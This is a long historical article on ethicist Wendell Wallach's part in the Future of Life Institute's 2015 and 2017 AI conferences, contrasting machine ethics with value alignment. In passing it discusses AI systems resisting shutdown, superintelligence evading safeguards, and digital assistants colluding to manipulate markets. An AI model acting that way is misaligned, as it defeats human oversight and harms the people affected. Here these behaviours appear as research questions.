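# Wendell Wallach at the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences

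## Machine ethics meets AI safety: Puerto Rico, January 2015

Wendell Wallach (born 1946) is an American ethicist at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics and an adviser to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York. He helped to shape machine ethics, the study of how to build computers and robots that take moral considerations into account in their choices. In January 2015 he attended a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014. FLI held aAfollow-up conference at Asilomar, California, two years later. Most of the discussion in Puerto Rico concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most kinds of thinking, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds it. Wallach came from machine ethics, a separate line of research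 that had started with much simpler machines.

### Wallach and *Moral Machines*

Before working on machine ethics, Wallach took part in the civil rights and anti-war movements of the 1960s and spent part of the 1970s as a spiritual mentor, as his colleague Anja Kaspersen recounted in Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021). He then founded two computer consulting companies, whose clients included PepsiCo International and the State of Connecticut. He later turned the companies over to their employees so that he could write books, noticed that he had fallen behind on cognitive science, and attended the first meeting of a Yale working group on technology and ethics that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Bonnie Kaplan had started. According to Wallach in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell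 Wallach* (2019), Bostrom left after about a year, Kaplan had an accident a year after that, and Wallach took over as chair. Bostrom went on to write *Superintelligence* (2014) and to speak in Puerto Rico, so the split that Wallach later described there was between people who had once belonged to the same working group.

At a conference in Baden-Baden, Wallach met Colin Allen, a philosopher of mind who had mostly worked on animal cognition. "I am not an ethicist!" Allen told an interviewer in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). He began with the technical question of whether a machine could compute what an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's requires. Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit, who had started the Baden-Baden workshop, began writing about what they called machine morality. Michael and Susan Anderson had meanwhile taken up the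 name "machine ethics", which became the more common name. Smit left the book project, and Wallach and Allen finished *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009), a survey of the young field.

The book contains a chart with two axes. One measures autonomy, roughly how much a machine does without a person directing it, and the other measures sensitivity to ethical considerations. Every tool has a place on it. A hammer scores nothing on either axis. A thermostat scores a little on both, since it senses the temperature and switches the heating by itself. (At the bottom of the scale "sensitivity" only means responding to something; a thermostat has no notion of anybody's comfort.)

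The chart has three bands. The lowest is operational morality, where the designers can foresee nearly every situation the machine will meet and program the right response to each. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, a similar article, presents this stage as a plain extension of the engineer's ordinary concern with safety. Functional morality begins where the designers can no longer foresee the situations the machine will meet, so it needs ethical subroutines to assess them for itself. The top band is full moral agency, with rights and responsibilities like those of a human being.

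A care robot illustrates the boundaries. Suppose it brings medicine to a housebound patient, who refuses the pill. If the designers anticipated refusal and programmed a response, such as calling a nurse, the robot is operationally moral and doesn't deliberate. Suppose instead that the medicine falls due just as the battery runs low. The philosopher Shannon Vallor used this second case in a report that Wallach edited (Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*). Vallor pointed out that the right choice could depend on how badly the patient needs that medicine and on what might happen if the robot does not recharge. Nobody can write out every such combination in advance, so the robot has to weigh these factors itself, which is functional morality. A full moral agent would be a machine that people could hold responsible for its decision.

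Wallach and Allen distinguished top-down from bottom-up methods of building ethics into machines. In a top-down method, engineers program in a theory or a set of rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics are the famous example, and Wallach likes to show how they fail by pointing out that a robot that must protect humans may not know whether the person holding a knife over a wounded soldier is a surgeon. In a bottom-up method, the machine learns right and wrong much as a child does, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for teaching machines. Wallach and Allen expected that any real solution would be a hybrid, perhaps one aimed at acquiring virtues, but machine learning in 2008 was nowhere near good enough to try it.

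James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, had proposed a similar scheme (Moor, 2006). Its first category, ethical-impact agents, covers any technology whose use has ethical consequences. Moor's stock example, as Wallach retells it, is the robot jockeys that replaced human jockeys in Arab camel races. Implicit ethical agents, such as cash machines and autopilots, are machines whose makers build safety in as a constraint. Explicit ethical agents reason about ethical principles, and full ethical agents have consciousness and free will. The scheme matches Wallach and Allen's only loosely, since they credit an autopilot with a degree of functional morality. But in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor shared their modest optimism that robots might someday act from ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them, at least in limited situations.

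Researchers still use this vocabulary. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, uses the term "functional morality" but notes that several philosophers doubt machine ethics can succeed. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) bases its criteria for language models partly on the idea, drawn from *Moral Machines*, that a system should be able to criticise the values in its training text as well as repeat them.

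At the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, Wallach's second book, *A Dangerous Master: How to Keep Technology from Slipping Beyond Our Control*, was due from Basic Books in June 2015. It was a primer on emerging technologies from synthetic biology to geoengineering. Wallach later told Carnegie Council that many readers gave up after a few chapters because he had frightened them. The final chapter discusses how to govern these technologies. By governance he means both hard law (legislation and regulation) and soft law (standards, codes of conduct, laboratory practices and insurance conditions that governments do not enforce directly).

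### Starting from the other end

Other people had approached the same subject by starting with the most advanced systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "friendly AI" for the problem of making a superintelligence safe for humans. Value alignment, a later and broader term, means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was among those who proposed it. In the debates of those years, it often meant more specifically that the system should learn those values by observing what people do.

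Vallor illustrates the need for alignment with a robot barista that learns to get coffee to customers faster, until it discovers that the fastest way is to throw the coffee in their faces. The owner gave the robot a clear goal but left out everything a human barista would have taken for granted. Vallor also explains how alignment differs from machine ethics. An aligned machine could be wholly amoral in its own reasoning, provided its goals stayed in line with people's, whereas machine ethicists want the machine to do at least some of the moral reasoning itself.

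Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that the two fields also started from different assumptions. Friendly AI researchers presumed a system with very high-order intelligence and asked how to align it, while machine ethicists presumed a fairly stupid one and expected gradual progress. When his interviewer described a future system that had learned the whole hierarchy of human preferences, Wallach objected only to the opening condition, "if we had". He answered that engineers would first have to solve lower-level problems, like what a preference or a norm is and how it applies in different contexts. His co-author was more dismissive. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) was sceptical of the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines suddenly surpass human intelligence, and thought that "friendly A.I." would need considerable progress on several scientific fronts.

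A serious objection is that a superintelligence could get around safeguards that work on a weaker machine, so we may learn little about controlling it from practice on care robots. In 2015 it was an open question whether work on near-term systems would apply to superintelligence.

### Three days in San Juan

FLI called its first conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the purpose was to identify research directions that would help maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge helped fund and organise it. FLI admitted no journalists and promised that nobody's statements would be shared outside the meeting without permission. It did not make the event public until it was over, as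 the LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* noted.

The Future of Life Institute's participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 biographies. It includes all three founders of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever (then at Google), Elon Musk, several economists and lawyers, and a sizeable group from institutes that study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The list is incomplete, since the writer Sam Harris appears in the group photograph but has no biography. Wallach has a biography and appears in the photograph.

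After an overview on the Saturday morning the participants had four themed sessions of three hours each:

- Saturday afternoon went to jobs and the economy, with talks by Andrew McAfee, James Manyika and Michael Osborne.
- Sunday morning was about how and when anyone might create human-level AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was one of the speakers.
- On Sunday afternoon Bostrom, Bart Selman, Tallinn and Musk took up the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself past human level.
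- Monday morning, the last session before people left, covered law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars and the rules for military systems.

Wallach and colleagues describe AGI safety as the primary agenda, with job losses as a further interest. This fits the timetable, in which human-level AI and its aftermath took up all of Sunday. They also mention a presentation on the United Nations talks in Geneva about banning lethal autonomous weapons. No talk on the programme has that title, but the most likely speaker is Heather Roff, who studied such weapons and spoke on the Monday.

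The programme lists neither Wallach nor Moor as a speaker or panellist. Wallach may still have spoken, since the panel line-ups begin "Panelists include" and so may be incomplete. Two afternoons also included time for breakout sessions on the beach, for which FLI published no names. Anything he said in those sessions or from the floor has not been made public.

In *2015 A Year in Review*, the Future of Life Institute reported that about 80 people had attended the conference and that its goal had been "successfully achieved". The institute added that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand. Conn (2015) made the same point about the start of the year in *The AI Wars*, written for the institute that December, but gave the conference only part of the credit for the change, alongside Bostrom's book, two open letters and Musk's $10 million donation for safety research.

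It is unclear how much the conference itself changed researchers' opinions. Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and one of the organisers, told the meeting that "a majority of AI researchers now express some concern about superintelligence", and attributed this to recent breakthroughs in perception and learning. A panel he co-chaired in 2009 had been sceptical of the whole idea. If Selman was right, opinion had begun to shift before the San Juan conference, and the conference turned a scattered concern into a research community. Francesca Rossi, another organiser, remembered it similarly at a 2018 panel with Wallach. Rossi said in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the community had started some years earlier but "was put together I think in Puerto Rico in 2015".

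### The backbenchers

In the 2019 interview, Wallach said that he and Moor were the only people at the Puerto Rico conference who had been active in machine ethics. He said that the two of them first encountered the concept of value alignment there, and that most of those who talked about it had little or no idea that machine ethics existed. Summing up the progress since then, he said that he and Moor, "the ethicists in the room", had been "backbenchers".

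That last remark is not literally true. Joshua Greene, who runs a moral cognition laboratory at Harvard, and Roff, a Kant scholar who works on the ethics of war, both gave talks in the law and ethics session. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had long worked on robots and drones, gave the first overview talk of the conference. Bostrom, a philosopher, had a prime slot. Huw Price and Toby Ord, also philosophers, attended, as did Margaret Boden, whose work combines philosophy with AI and psychology. The programme did include ethics, though several of these philosophers belonged to institutes concerned with existential risk and would have shared the organisers' sense of what mattered.

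The claim about machine ethics holds up better, depending on how the field is defined. None of the people just named has machine ethics in their conference biography, and neither does Moor, whose biography focuses on his pioneering work in computer ethics. However, Bill Hibbard had written a book called *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, and Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares all worked on friendly AI or on aligning advanced systems. Wallach's own biography on the list describes *Moral Machines* as mapping a field "variously called machine ethics, machine morality, computational morality, or friendly AI". By that definition, he had at least three more colleagues in San Juan. The sharp boundary in his 2019 account is one he either drew later or left out of his 2015 biography.

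His memory of first hearing about value alignment there is harder to check. The phrase does not appear in the programme or the biographies, although they do include the idea. Nicholas Hay, a student of Russell's, wanted systems that "robustly learn to share our values".

### The fields that were missing

According to Wallach and colleagues, he also "was struck by the paucity" of people from machine ethics, engineering ethics, resilience engineering, joint cognitive systems, and the study of complex adaptive systems and the accidents they produce. At the 2018 panel he said, a little more loosely, that many fields were absent or "did not really have a voice". The biographies support him, since none of the 77 mentions engineering ethics, resilience engineering or the analysis of accidents. The closest match is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's involvement in a project on systemic risk.

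Engineering ethics trains engineers to notice the moral problems in their own work, and AI research could have used some of that training. Rossi recalled that the field's first attitude had been "somebody else will think about this". The study of joint cognitive systems treats people and machines as a single unit doing a job together. Investigators of air disasters have learned how hard it is to coordinate pilots, autopilots and traffic controllers, which is a problem for safety plans that rely on a human stepping in. According to research on complex adaptive systems, a machine operating in daily life has to adapt to surroundings that also change, so it may behave in ways that nobody anticipated.

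I suspect the biggest loss was the work on system accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow described failures that happen even when no one did anything wrong. In value alignment, the danger lies in the machine's goals. But on Perrow's view, a machine with exactly the right goals could still contribute to a catastrophe, because failures can come from how the parts of a system interact.

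Resilience engineering accepts that failures will happen and designs systems to recover from them with minimal damage. The AGI researchers had a good answer, which Russell gave in the report that Wallach edited. He observed that people could always reset a stupid machine and try again, but probably could not do so once a machine was more capable than its designers and connected to the internet. Wallach and colleagues concede that the missing disciplines tend to address nearer-term problems. They conclude that the organisers either knew little about this work or did not consider it a priority. The second explanation would be understandable for a meeting mainly about AGI.

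The experts were not hard to find. David Woods of Ohio State University worked on cognitive systems engineering, Mary "Missy" Cummings of Duke University ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy, and Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia was a professor of applied ethics. None of them is on the Puerto Rico list, but all three later took part in the workshops that Wallach ran with an FLI grant.

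## The research priorities and the workshops Wallach led, 2015 to 2018

Shortly after the San Juan meeting, FLI released an open letter about the direction of AI research, which Galef (2015) announced on the institute's website on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is short and fairly mild. It says that AI is progressing steadily, that the field has mostly worked on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and that researchers should now also study how to make these systems do what people want. More than 11,000 people have signed it.

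Wallach signed the letter early. *AI Magazine* printed it that winter under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with the earliest signatories listed in the order they signed. The last two names are James Moor and Wendell Wallach. The list of prominent signatories on FLI's page ends sooner and does not include him.

### The research agenda

The letter came with a longer document that gave examples of the research its signatories had in mind. The final version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), divides this research into short-term and long-term priorities. Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, was FLI's president. The three took input from people who had attended the San Juan conference,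 and they thank 18 attendees and other colleagues by name for feedback, "and many others". Wallach is not one of the 18, and there is no sign that he wrote any of the text.

The short-term priorities cover the economy, law and ethics, and computer science. The computer science has four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
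- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do something unwanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to step in once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Validity is the part closest to value alignment. A proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ was the wrong thing to require. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt. The designers should have required a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because "beneficial"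 and "desirable" have no formal definition to check the requirement against.

The long-term priorities repeat the same four headings for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Under control, for instance, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" points out that a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish. The paper calls for research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people shut them down or change their goals. It argues that a non-negligible chance of building systems this capable is enough to justify the work now, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify home insurance.

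"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists five topics under law and ethics: liability for autonomous vehicles, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy and professional ethics. On liability, it notes that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". It also covers how to judge a policy, for example by whether compliance can be verified and whether the policy can adapt over time.

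### What the authors knew about machine ethics

The published priorities count against a strong reading of Wallach's claim that most alignment researchers in San Juan had hardly heard of machine ethics. The document lists machine ethics by name, and Russell and colleagues cite Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* in the passage on validity. They draw a practical point from it: applying an ethical theory takes computing time, so a machine that has to act quickly in a dangerous situation may need an approximation that is faster to compute. They also cite a paper on ethical reasoning by the philosopher John Sullins, who later came to Wallach's workshops.

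"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" takes a narrow view of machine ethics. The questions it lists under that heading are how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage, how lawyers and ethicists should involve the public, and whether national standards should cover such trade-offs. These are mostly questions for policymakers. The list omits Wallach and Allen's central question, which was how to build a machine that notices a moral problem in the first place.

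Russell and colleagues later doubt that designers could spell out human preferences across broad domains "in the style of near-future machine ethics". They point out that nobody knows how to write a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that captures an entire body of law. Even a literal rendering would work badly, since the law assumes that people with shared background values will interpret it case by case. They suggest that machines should learn values instead, for example by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behaviour. Wallach and Allen had also rejected a purely rule-based approach and wanted machines to learn, so the criticism applied to only half of what machine ethicists had proposed.

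The timing also weakens the citation as evidence against Wallach. An early version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, is dated 23 January 2015, after the conference. Somebody in San Juan, perhaps Moor or Wallach himself, could have told the authors about the book.

### The money

According to Wallach and colleagues, Elon Musk committed $10 million to AI safety research during the Puerto Rico meeting. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also contributed money, dates the announcement to after the conference. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that helped organise the conference, reported the gift on 15 January. The accounts are compatible if Musk made the promise in San Juan and announced it later. Musk gave the open letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Most of the money was for technical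 research, and the rest for fields such as law, ethics and economics.

Nearly 300 teams applied. The Future of Life Institute announced that it had chosen 37 of them and planned to award about $7 million (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). It later put the round's total at $6.5 million (*2015 AI Safety Grant Program*). The largest recommended grant, $1.5 million, was for a research centre under Nick Bostrom.

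Wallach applied with Russell and Bart Selman through The Hastings Center. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, joined as a fourth co-chair because the project needed someone who knew how governments regulate new technologies. The Future of Life Institute's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* records a recommended grant of $180,000 with Wallach as primary investigator. That was the largest of the four conference and education grants, though less than 3 per cent of the programme's total funding.

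The application followed from Wallach's observation in Puerto Rico that researchers in separate fields were working on parts of the same problem without knowing about one another, so they missed gaps and sometimes repeated others' work. The applicants promised three workshops, a special report, an issue of a scholarly journal and two public symposia. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* confirms the workshops, the recommendations and public events in New York and at Yale, but does not mention a journal issue.

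FLI also supported machine ethics more directly. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, won a grant to build a system that would make moral judgements using rights, family roles, past promises and intentions as well as consequences. He later took part in the Hastings workshops, so FLI funded at least one other project besides Wallach's that connected the fields.

### Three workshops

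The date of the first workshop is uncertain. In their introduction, Wallach and colleagues write that the series began in the fall of 2015, but Russell writes in the same report that the first workshop was in April 2016. Russell's date is more specific and probably right. FLI expected most of its grants to start by September 2015, so the introduction may refer to the start of the project. The third workshop was in spring 2018, and the report does not give a date for the second.

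Each workshop lasted two days and had 20 to 25 participants. The appendix lists 50 names. Several machine ethicists came, including Colin Allen, Ronald Arkin and Selmer Bringsjord. Russell, his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Nate Soares of MIRI came from the alignment field. The participants also included Dewey, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook.

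At the first workshop the main participants introduced their approaches, and at the second they went into value alignment and machine ethics in more depth. The third used a case study about digital assistants. Participants at the first and third also discussed Wallach and Marchant's plan for a governance coordinating committee. The participants agreed to set aside technological unemployment, lethal autonomous weapons and explicitly legal questions, because other groups were giving these more attention. Algorithmic bias and transparency hardly came up at the first workshop, but both were central to the field within two years.

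Much of the discussion was tense. AI researchers tended to think the ethicists made everything too complicated, and the ethicists found the researchers' proposals naive. David Roscoe, who chairs an advisory council at The Hastings Center and described himself as the only layperson in the room, saw a similar tension between people inside the AI industry and everyone else. He added that participants challenged one another "respectfully and without hostility".

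Wallach and colleagues claim that the workshops played a "seminal role" in creating a community around AI safety and ethics, though they admit that nobody can measure it. Some of their evidence is weak. They describe how Francesca Rossi's profile grew after the first workshop, but she was already president of the main international AI conference body when she signed the open letter in January 2015. A better example is the third workshop's long discussion of guidelines for children and AI, which helped inspire a joint initiative by UNICEF and the World Economic Forum.

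### Can a machine treat justice as a preference?

Shannon Vallor's and Russell's essays for the Hastings report together contain the main dispute. Vallor set out to summarise both sides, while Russell defended his own research programme.

Alignment researchers describe human values in terms of preferences and utility functions. Vallor reports that many ethicists doubt whether justice, freedom or dignity can be adequately expressed in these terms. These values conflict, and the right balance depends on the circumstances. People usually respect one another's autonomy even when this makes them less safe, since otherwise anyone could be locked up for their own protection. They also accept seat belt laws and compulsory vaccination. People can give reasons for these judgements, but no fixed rule generates them. Vallor also argues that neither the preferences people express nor the ones they have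 acted on reliably show what they ought to do.

The alignment researchers replied that misreading human values was the problem they were trying to solve. Russell's approach is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which his group at Berkeley had developed by the time of the first workshop. CIRL models the situation as a game played by a human and a machine. The human wants certain things and mostly behaves accordingly. The machine's only goal is to bring those things about, but it starts out uncertain what they are.

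This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to the human. Suppose it estimates that an action is equally likely to gain its user 10 points or lose them 6. Acting at once yields an average of 2 points (½ × 10 − ½ × 6). If the machine lets the user veto the action, and the user knows which case it is, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the average rises to 5. So the machine does better by asking, or by not disabling its off switch. A machine that was already certain would gain nothing by waiting. Russell claims that, under certain assumptions, a machine playing this game optimally has positive expected value for the human.

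CIRL is a good answer to the worry that a machine will misjudge what people want, but it is less clear that it answers Vallor's complaint that what people want may differ from what is right. Russell conceded many difficulties. He asked whether machines should ignore sadistic or envious preferences. Kahneman had argued that the self who lives through an experience and the self who remembers it can disagree about how good it was, so it is unclear which one a machine should serve. A machine might also satisfy people by changing what they want, as Russell thought social media algorithms had already done to political opinions. A machine that serves many people also has to weigh their preferences against one another, a problem moral philosophers and economists have long studied. Russell wrote that the workshops had been "extremely useful" in showing how much his work depended on the social sciences.

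### Does a safe machine need moral reasons?

Machine ethicists want the machine itself to use concepts such as rights and duties. Vallor borrows an argument from Plato's *Euthyphro* that a good person does certain things because they are already right, not made right by who does them. Someone who acts for moral reasons can explain the action, answer for its results, negotiate with people who disagree and learn from mistakes. Vallor argues that a machine that has learned only the pattern of moral behaviour can do none of this and will perform worse as a result. Designers would also have to choose whom the machine should watch, since much human behaviour is neither safe nor ethical.

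Russell replied with a story about two people who each give a dollar to Connie, a homeless woman with two children. Alice does it by reflex. Bob is moved by her situation, considers alternatives such as a donation to the local shelter, and decides to give. A virtue ethicist might see extra value in Bob's response. But if Alice and Bob are machines with no subjective experience, Russell saw no reason to care which computation produced the dollar. He argued that people build machines to bring about consequences, so they should judge the machines by those consequences.

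The argument is convincing if the consequences are identical. Vallor predicts that they won't be, because a machine without reasons will go wrong in situations unlike those it learned from. This is partly an empirical question, and nobody at the workshops had a system that could settle it. Vallor also makes inverse reinforcement learning sound more like imitation than it is. Russell wanted machines to infer the goals behind behaviour, so that a machine watching a chess player blunder would not conclude that the player wanted to lose.

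Vallor was just as frank about the machine ethicists' problems. Many of their working systems relied on formal rules, which are brittle. A machine that must never lie will tell a murderer where the intended victim is hiding. Its designers can't list every exception in advance, and if they add more duties, they need a ranking that holds in every situation, which no one has found. She therefore took seriously a hybrid in which the machine starts with simple rules, copies good examples and gradually develops judgement, much as Aristotle thought people acquire virtues. She admitted that this was purely hypothetical. It might require artificial emotions, and it could be wrong to build a machine that can suffer.

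Defenders of value alignment objected to the hybrid, arguing that moral reasoning is superfluous if machines can learn to stay aligned by observation. They also argued that it may be dangerous, because a machine that thinks for itself about ethics might reach conclusions that diverge from human morality and interests.

### The ten-percent argument and the digital assistant

The participants also disagreed about whether work on present-day systems would help with AGI. Some of those most worried about superintelligence doubted that safeguards for weaker machines would work on it. Many machine ethicists thought AGI was a distraction from harms already happening and would take scarce research money.

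At one of the workshops, Russell asked whether even a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within fifty years would be reason to start work on controlling it now. Everyone there agreed that they should take the possibility seriously. Vallor describes a stronger version of the argument, in which even a 1 per cent chance would justify urgent work, as it would for an asteroid heading towards Earth. The argument is hard to resist, but it leaves open how much to spend and on what. As Wallach and colleagues point out, a sceptic can accept it and still believe that the best preparation for AGI is to make today's systems safe.

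They also argued for doing so because future systems will probably grow out of whatever technology solves today's problems. If nobody can explain how deep learning systems reach their outputs, people may decide not to use them for critical decisions, and advanced AI might then develop from something else. Carla Gomes and Selman, both at Cornell, were less hopeful about explanations. They compared two chess programs, IBM's Deep Blue and DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero is the stronger player, but it relies heavily on a neural network's judgement of each position, and an unusual position might fool the network. Deep Blue searches systematically through possible moves, a method that people understand even if they can't follow every step. Gomes and Selman therefore considered Deep Blue more trustworthy.

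The case study at the third workshop showed how one product can raise both near-term and long-term problems. It began with a digital assistant that books restaurants and buys airline tickets. The assistant then learns all of its user's preferences and starts to pursue them on its own, with access to credit cards, email and bank accounts. It has to treat a command as evidence of what the user wants, and to decide when a possible mistake would be worse than interrupting the user with a question. It must also avoid stealing on the user's behalf or constantly pestering other people.

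In the next stage the assistants cooperate, at first to find a time when everyone can meet. Later they coordinate share purchases for their users' mutual benefit, which begins to look like illegal collusion to manipulate a market. Each assistant might be doing what its own user would like, so aligning each one with its user would not prevent the harm. Russell's framework allows for this problem, since he wanted machines to weigh other people's preferences too. But the problem also resembles the system accidents that Wallach had been struck to find missing from the Puerto Rico agenda.

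### Virtue, and the wait for a breakthrough

Vallor ended her essay by proposing that machine ethicists and alignment researchers work together. The ethicists could use inverse reinforcement learning to make their rule-based systems less brittle, and could help alignment researchers make their utility functions more sensitive to context. She and Wallach then developed the idea of machine virtue in a joint paper, *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue* (2020). Wallach told the Future of Life Institute in November 2019 that he and Vallor were proposing that analytical approaches alone would not produce machines people could trust.

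In the same interview he was unimpressed by the progress of either field. When the interviewer asked for working examples of machine ethics, he answered that "there really isn't much". He was still waiting for "some great implementation breakthroughs" and thought that both fields had done things in the wrong order. But he saw the two fields converging. The alignment researchers' first experiments used such limited systems that he considered them effectively machine ethics experiments.

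His remark about breakthroughs is now out of date. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution, and the version published in 2026 mostly explains the values and judgement the company hopes for, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. This is close to the hybrid that Wallach and Allen described in *Moral Machines*, since people write down the principles and the model learns how to apply them. Vallor's objection still has some force, because a model could learn to give good moral reasons without those reasons determining its behaviour.

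## Wallach's talk and panel at Asilomar, January 2017

In January 2017 FLI held its second conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar on the California coast. Researchers with FLI grants met first, on 4 and 5 January, to report on their projects. The main conference began with a reception on the evening of the 5th and ended at lunchtime on the 8th. The programme, published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), lists Wallach in both parts, whereas the San Juan programme two years earlier had not named him. He gave a talk as a grant winner on Thursday 5 January and sat on a panel about AI and ethics on Sunday 8 January.

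### His place in the programme

Wallach spoke because he had won a grant. Five people spoke on governance and ethics that afternoon: Nick Bostrom, Wallach, Heather Roff, Peter Asaro of the New School and Moshe Vardi of Rice University. The three-hour session included three other talks and two panels, so none of the five can have spoken for long. The grant winners working on value learning, verification and control had each followed their talks with a panel on future directions, but the programme lists none for governance and ethics, the only group of grant winners without one.

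The Sunday panel is better evidence that his standing had risen, because the organisers had to choose him for it. He sat with Kay Firth-Butterfield, who worked with the engineers' professional body IEEE; Francesca Rossi, by then at IBM as well as the University of Padua; Huw Price of Cambridge; and Margaret Boden of Sussex. FLI filmed the discussion, but the programme lists only the participants.

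Ethics had much the same place in the timetable as in San Juan, sharing the final morning with law and policy after a whole Saturday on human-level AI and superintelligence. But that morning now had three panels with 17 people, including speakers from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who was glad to catch up with Wallach there, called the conference a "rare meeting of minds" in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), Wallach's co-chair at the Hastings workshops, Bart Selman, called the progress since Puerto Rico "very dramatic" and said that AI researchers could learn from people who had studied ethics for centuries.

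Wallach's complaint about missing fields still applied in part. FLI's published list of Asilomar attendees does not include James Moor, as well as David Woods, Missy Cummings and Deborah Johnson from the Hastings workshops.

### The "Silo-Busting" slides

Wallach called his talk "Silo-Busting: Building a Transdisciplinary Community for Beneficial AI". The title page of his slides (Wallach 2016, *Silo-Busting*) has the wrong year. The slides are an outline with a few words to a line, so they show which topics he chose but not how he argued for them. One of the first slides has only Hamlet's "Alas, poor Yorick! I knew him", without any indication of how Wallach used the quotation.

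Next he listed 18 fields, some overlapping. They included the ones he had missed in Puerto Rico, such as resilience engineering and joint cognitive systems, along with testing and forensics (the investigation of accidents). He also added affective computing (systems that detect or imitate emotions), deontic logic (the formal logic of obligation and permission) and agile governance. Value alignment had its own slide, with only Stuart Russell's name.

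On his slide about the workshops, Wallach dated the first to April 2016, which supports Russell's recollection, and the second to October or November of that year. The Office of Naval Research, the World Economic Forum and IEEE had sent representatives. He planned the third for April 2018, on practical near-term problems whose solutions would "lay foundations for solving the control problem", the problem of keeping a very capable AI under human control. In planning this, he sided with the workshop participants who thought near-term work would help with AGI.

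He listed six tensions:

- general misunderstandings over language and terms
- the languages of ethics
- near-term problems against AGI and existential risk
- social theorists against physical scientists and engineers
- how easy or difficult the challenge is
- "naysaying" against ways forward

Russell later gave an example of the trouble with ethical language. He told the Carnegie Council audience in 2018 that most AI researchers, if they thought about it at all, would add up everyone's preferences. After he explained his ideas at Westminster Abbey, a canon told him that "this utilitarianism is complete crap", because it leaves out rights and virtues. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he had met the opposite complaint from technologists, who sometimes ask what ethicists have to offer if they can't say what is right and wrong. He suggested that ethics may be more about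 finding a way through uncertainty than dictating answers.

In the Hastings report, Wallach and Gary Marchant proposed that ethicists join design teams "not as naysayers, but as fellow designers". For example, if a team decides at the outset who will be responsible when a system fails, the engineers may choose a different platform to build it on. An ethicist who joins after the product is finished can do little except object.

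### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Much of the rest of the talk was about governance. Wallach presented a model he had developed with Marchant, who is not on the Asilomar list. The model predates FLI, so it did not come out of FLI's grant. *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Marchant and Wallach 2013), presented at a conference in Phoenix in May 2013, has almost the same bullet points.

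In his fuller accounts of the model, Wallach starts with two problems that are not on the Asilomar slides. One, the pacing problem, is that scientists and companies develop technologies much faster than governments can put legal and ethical oversight in place. In the Hastings report, he and Marchant argued that this gap was growing because legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down while AI development was speeding up.

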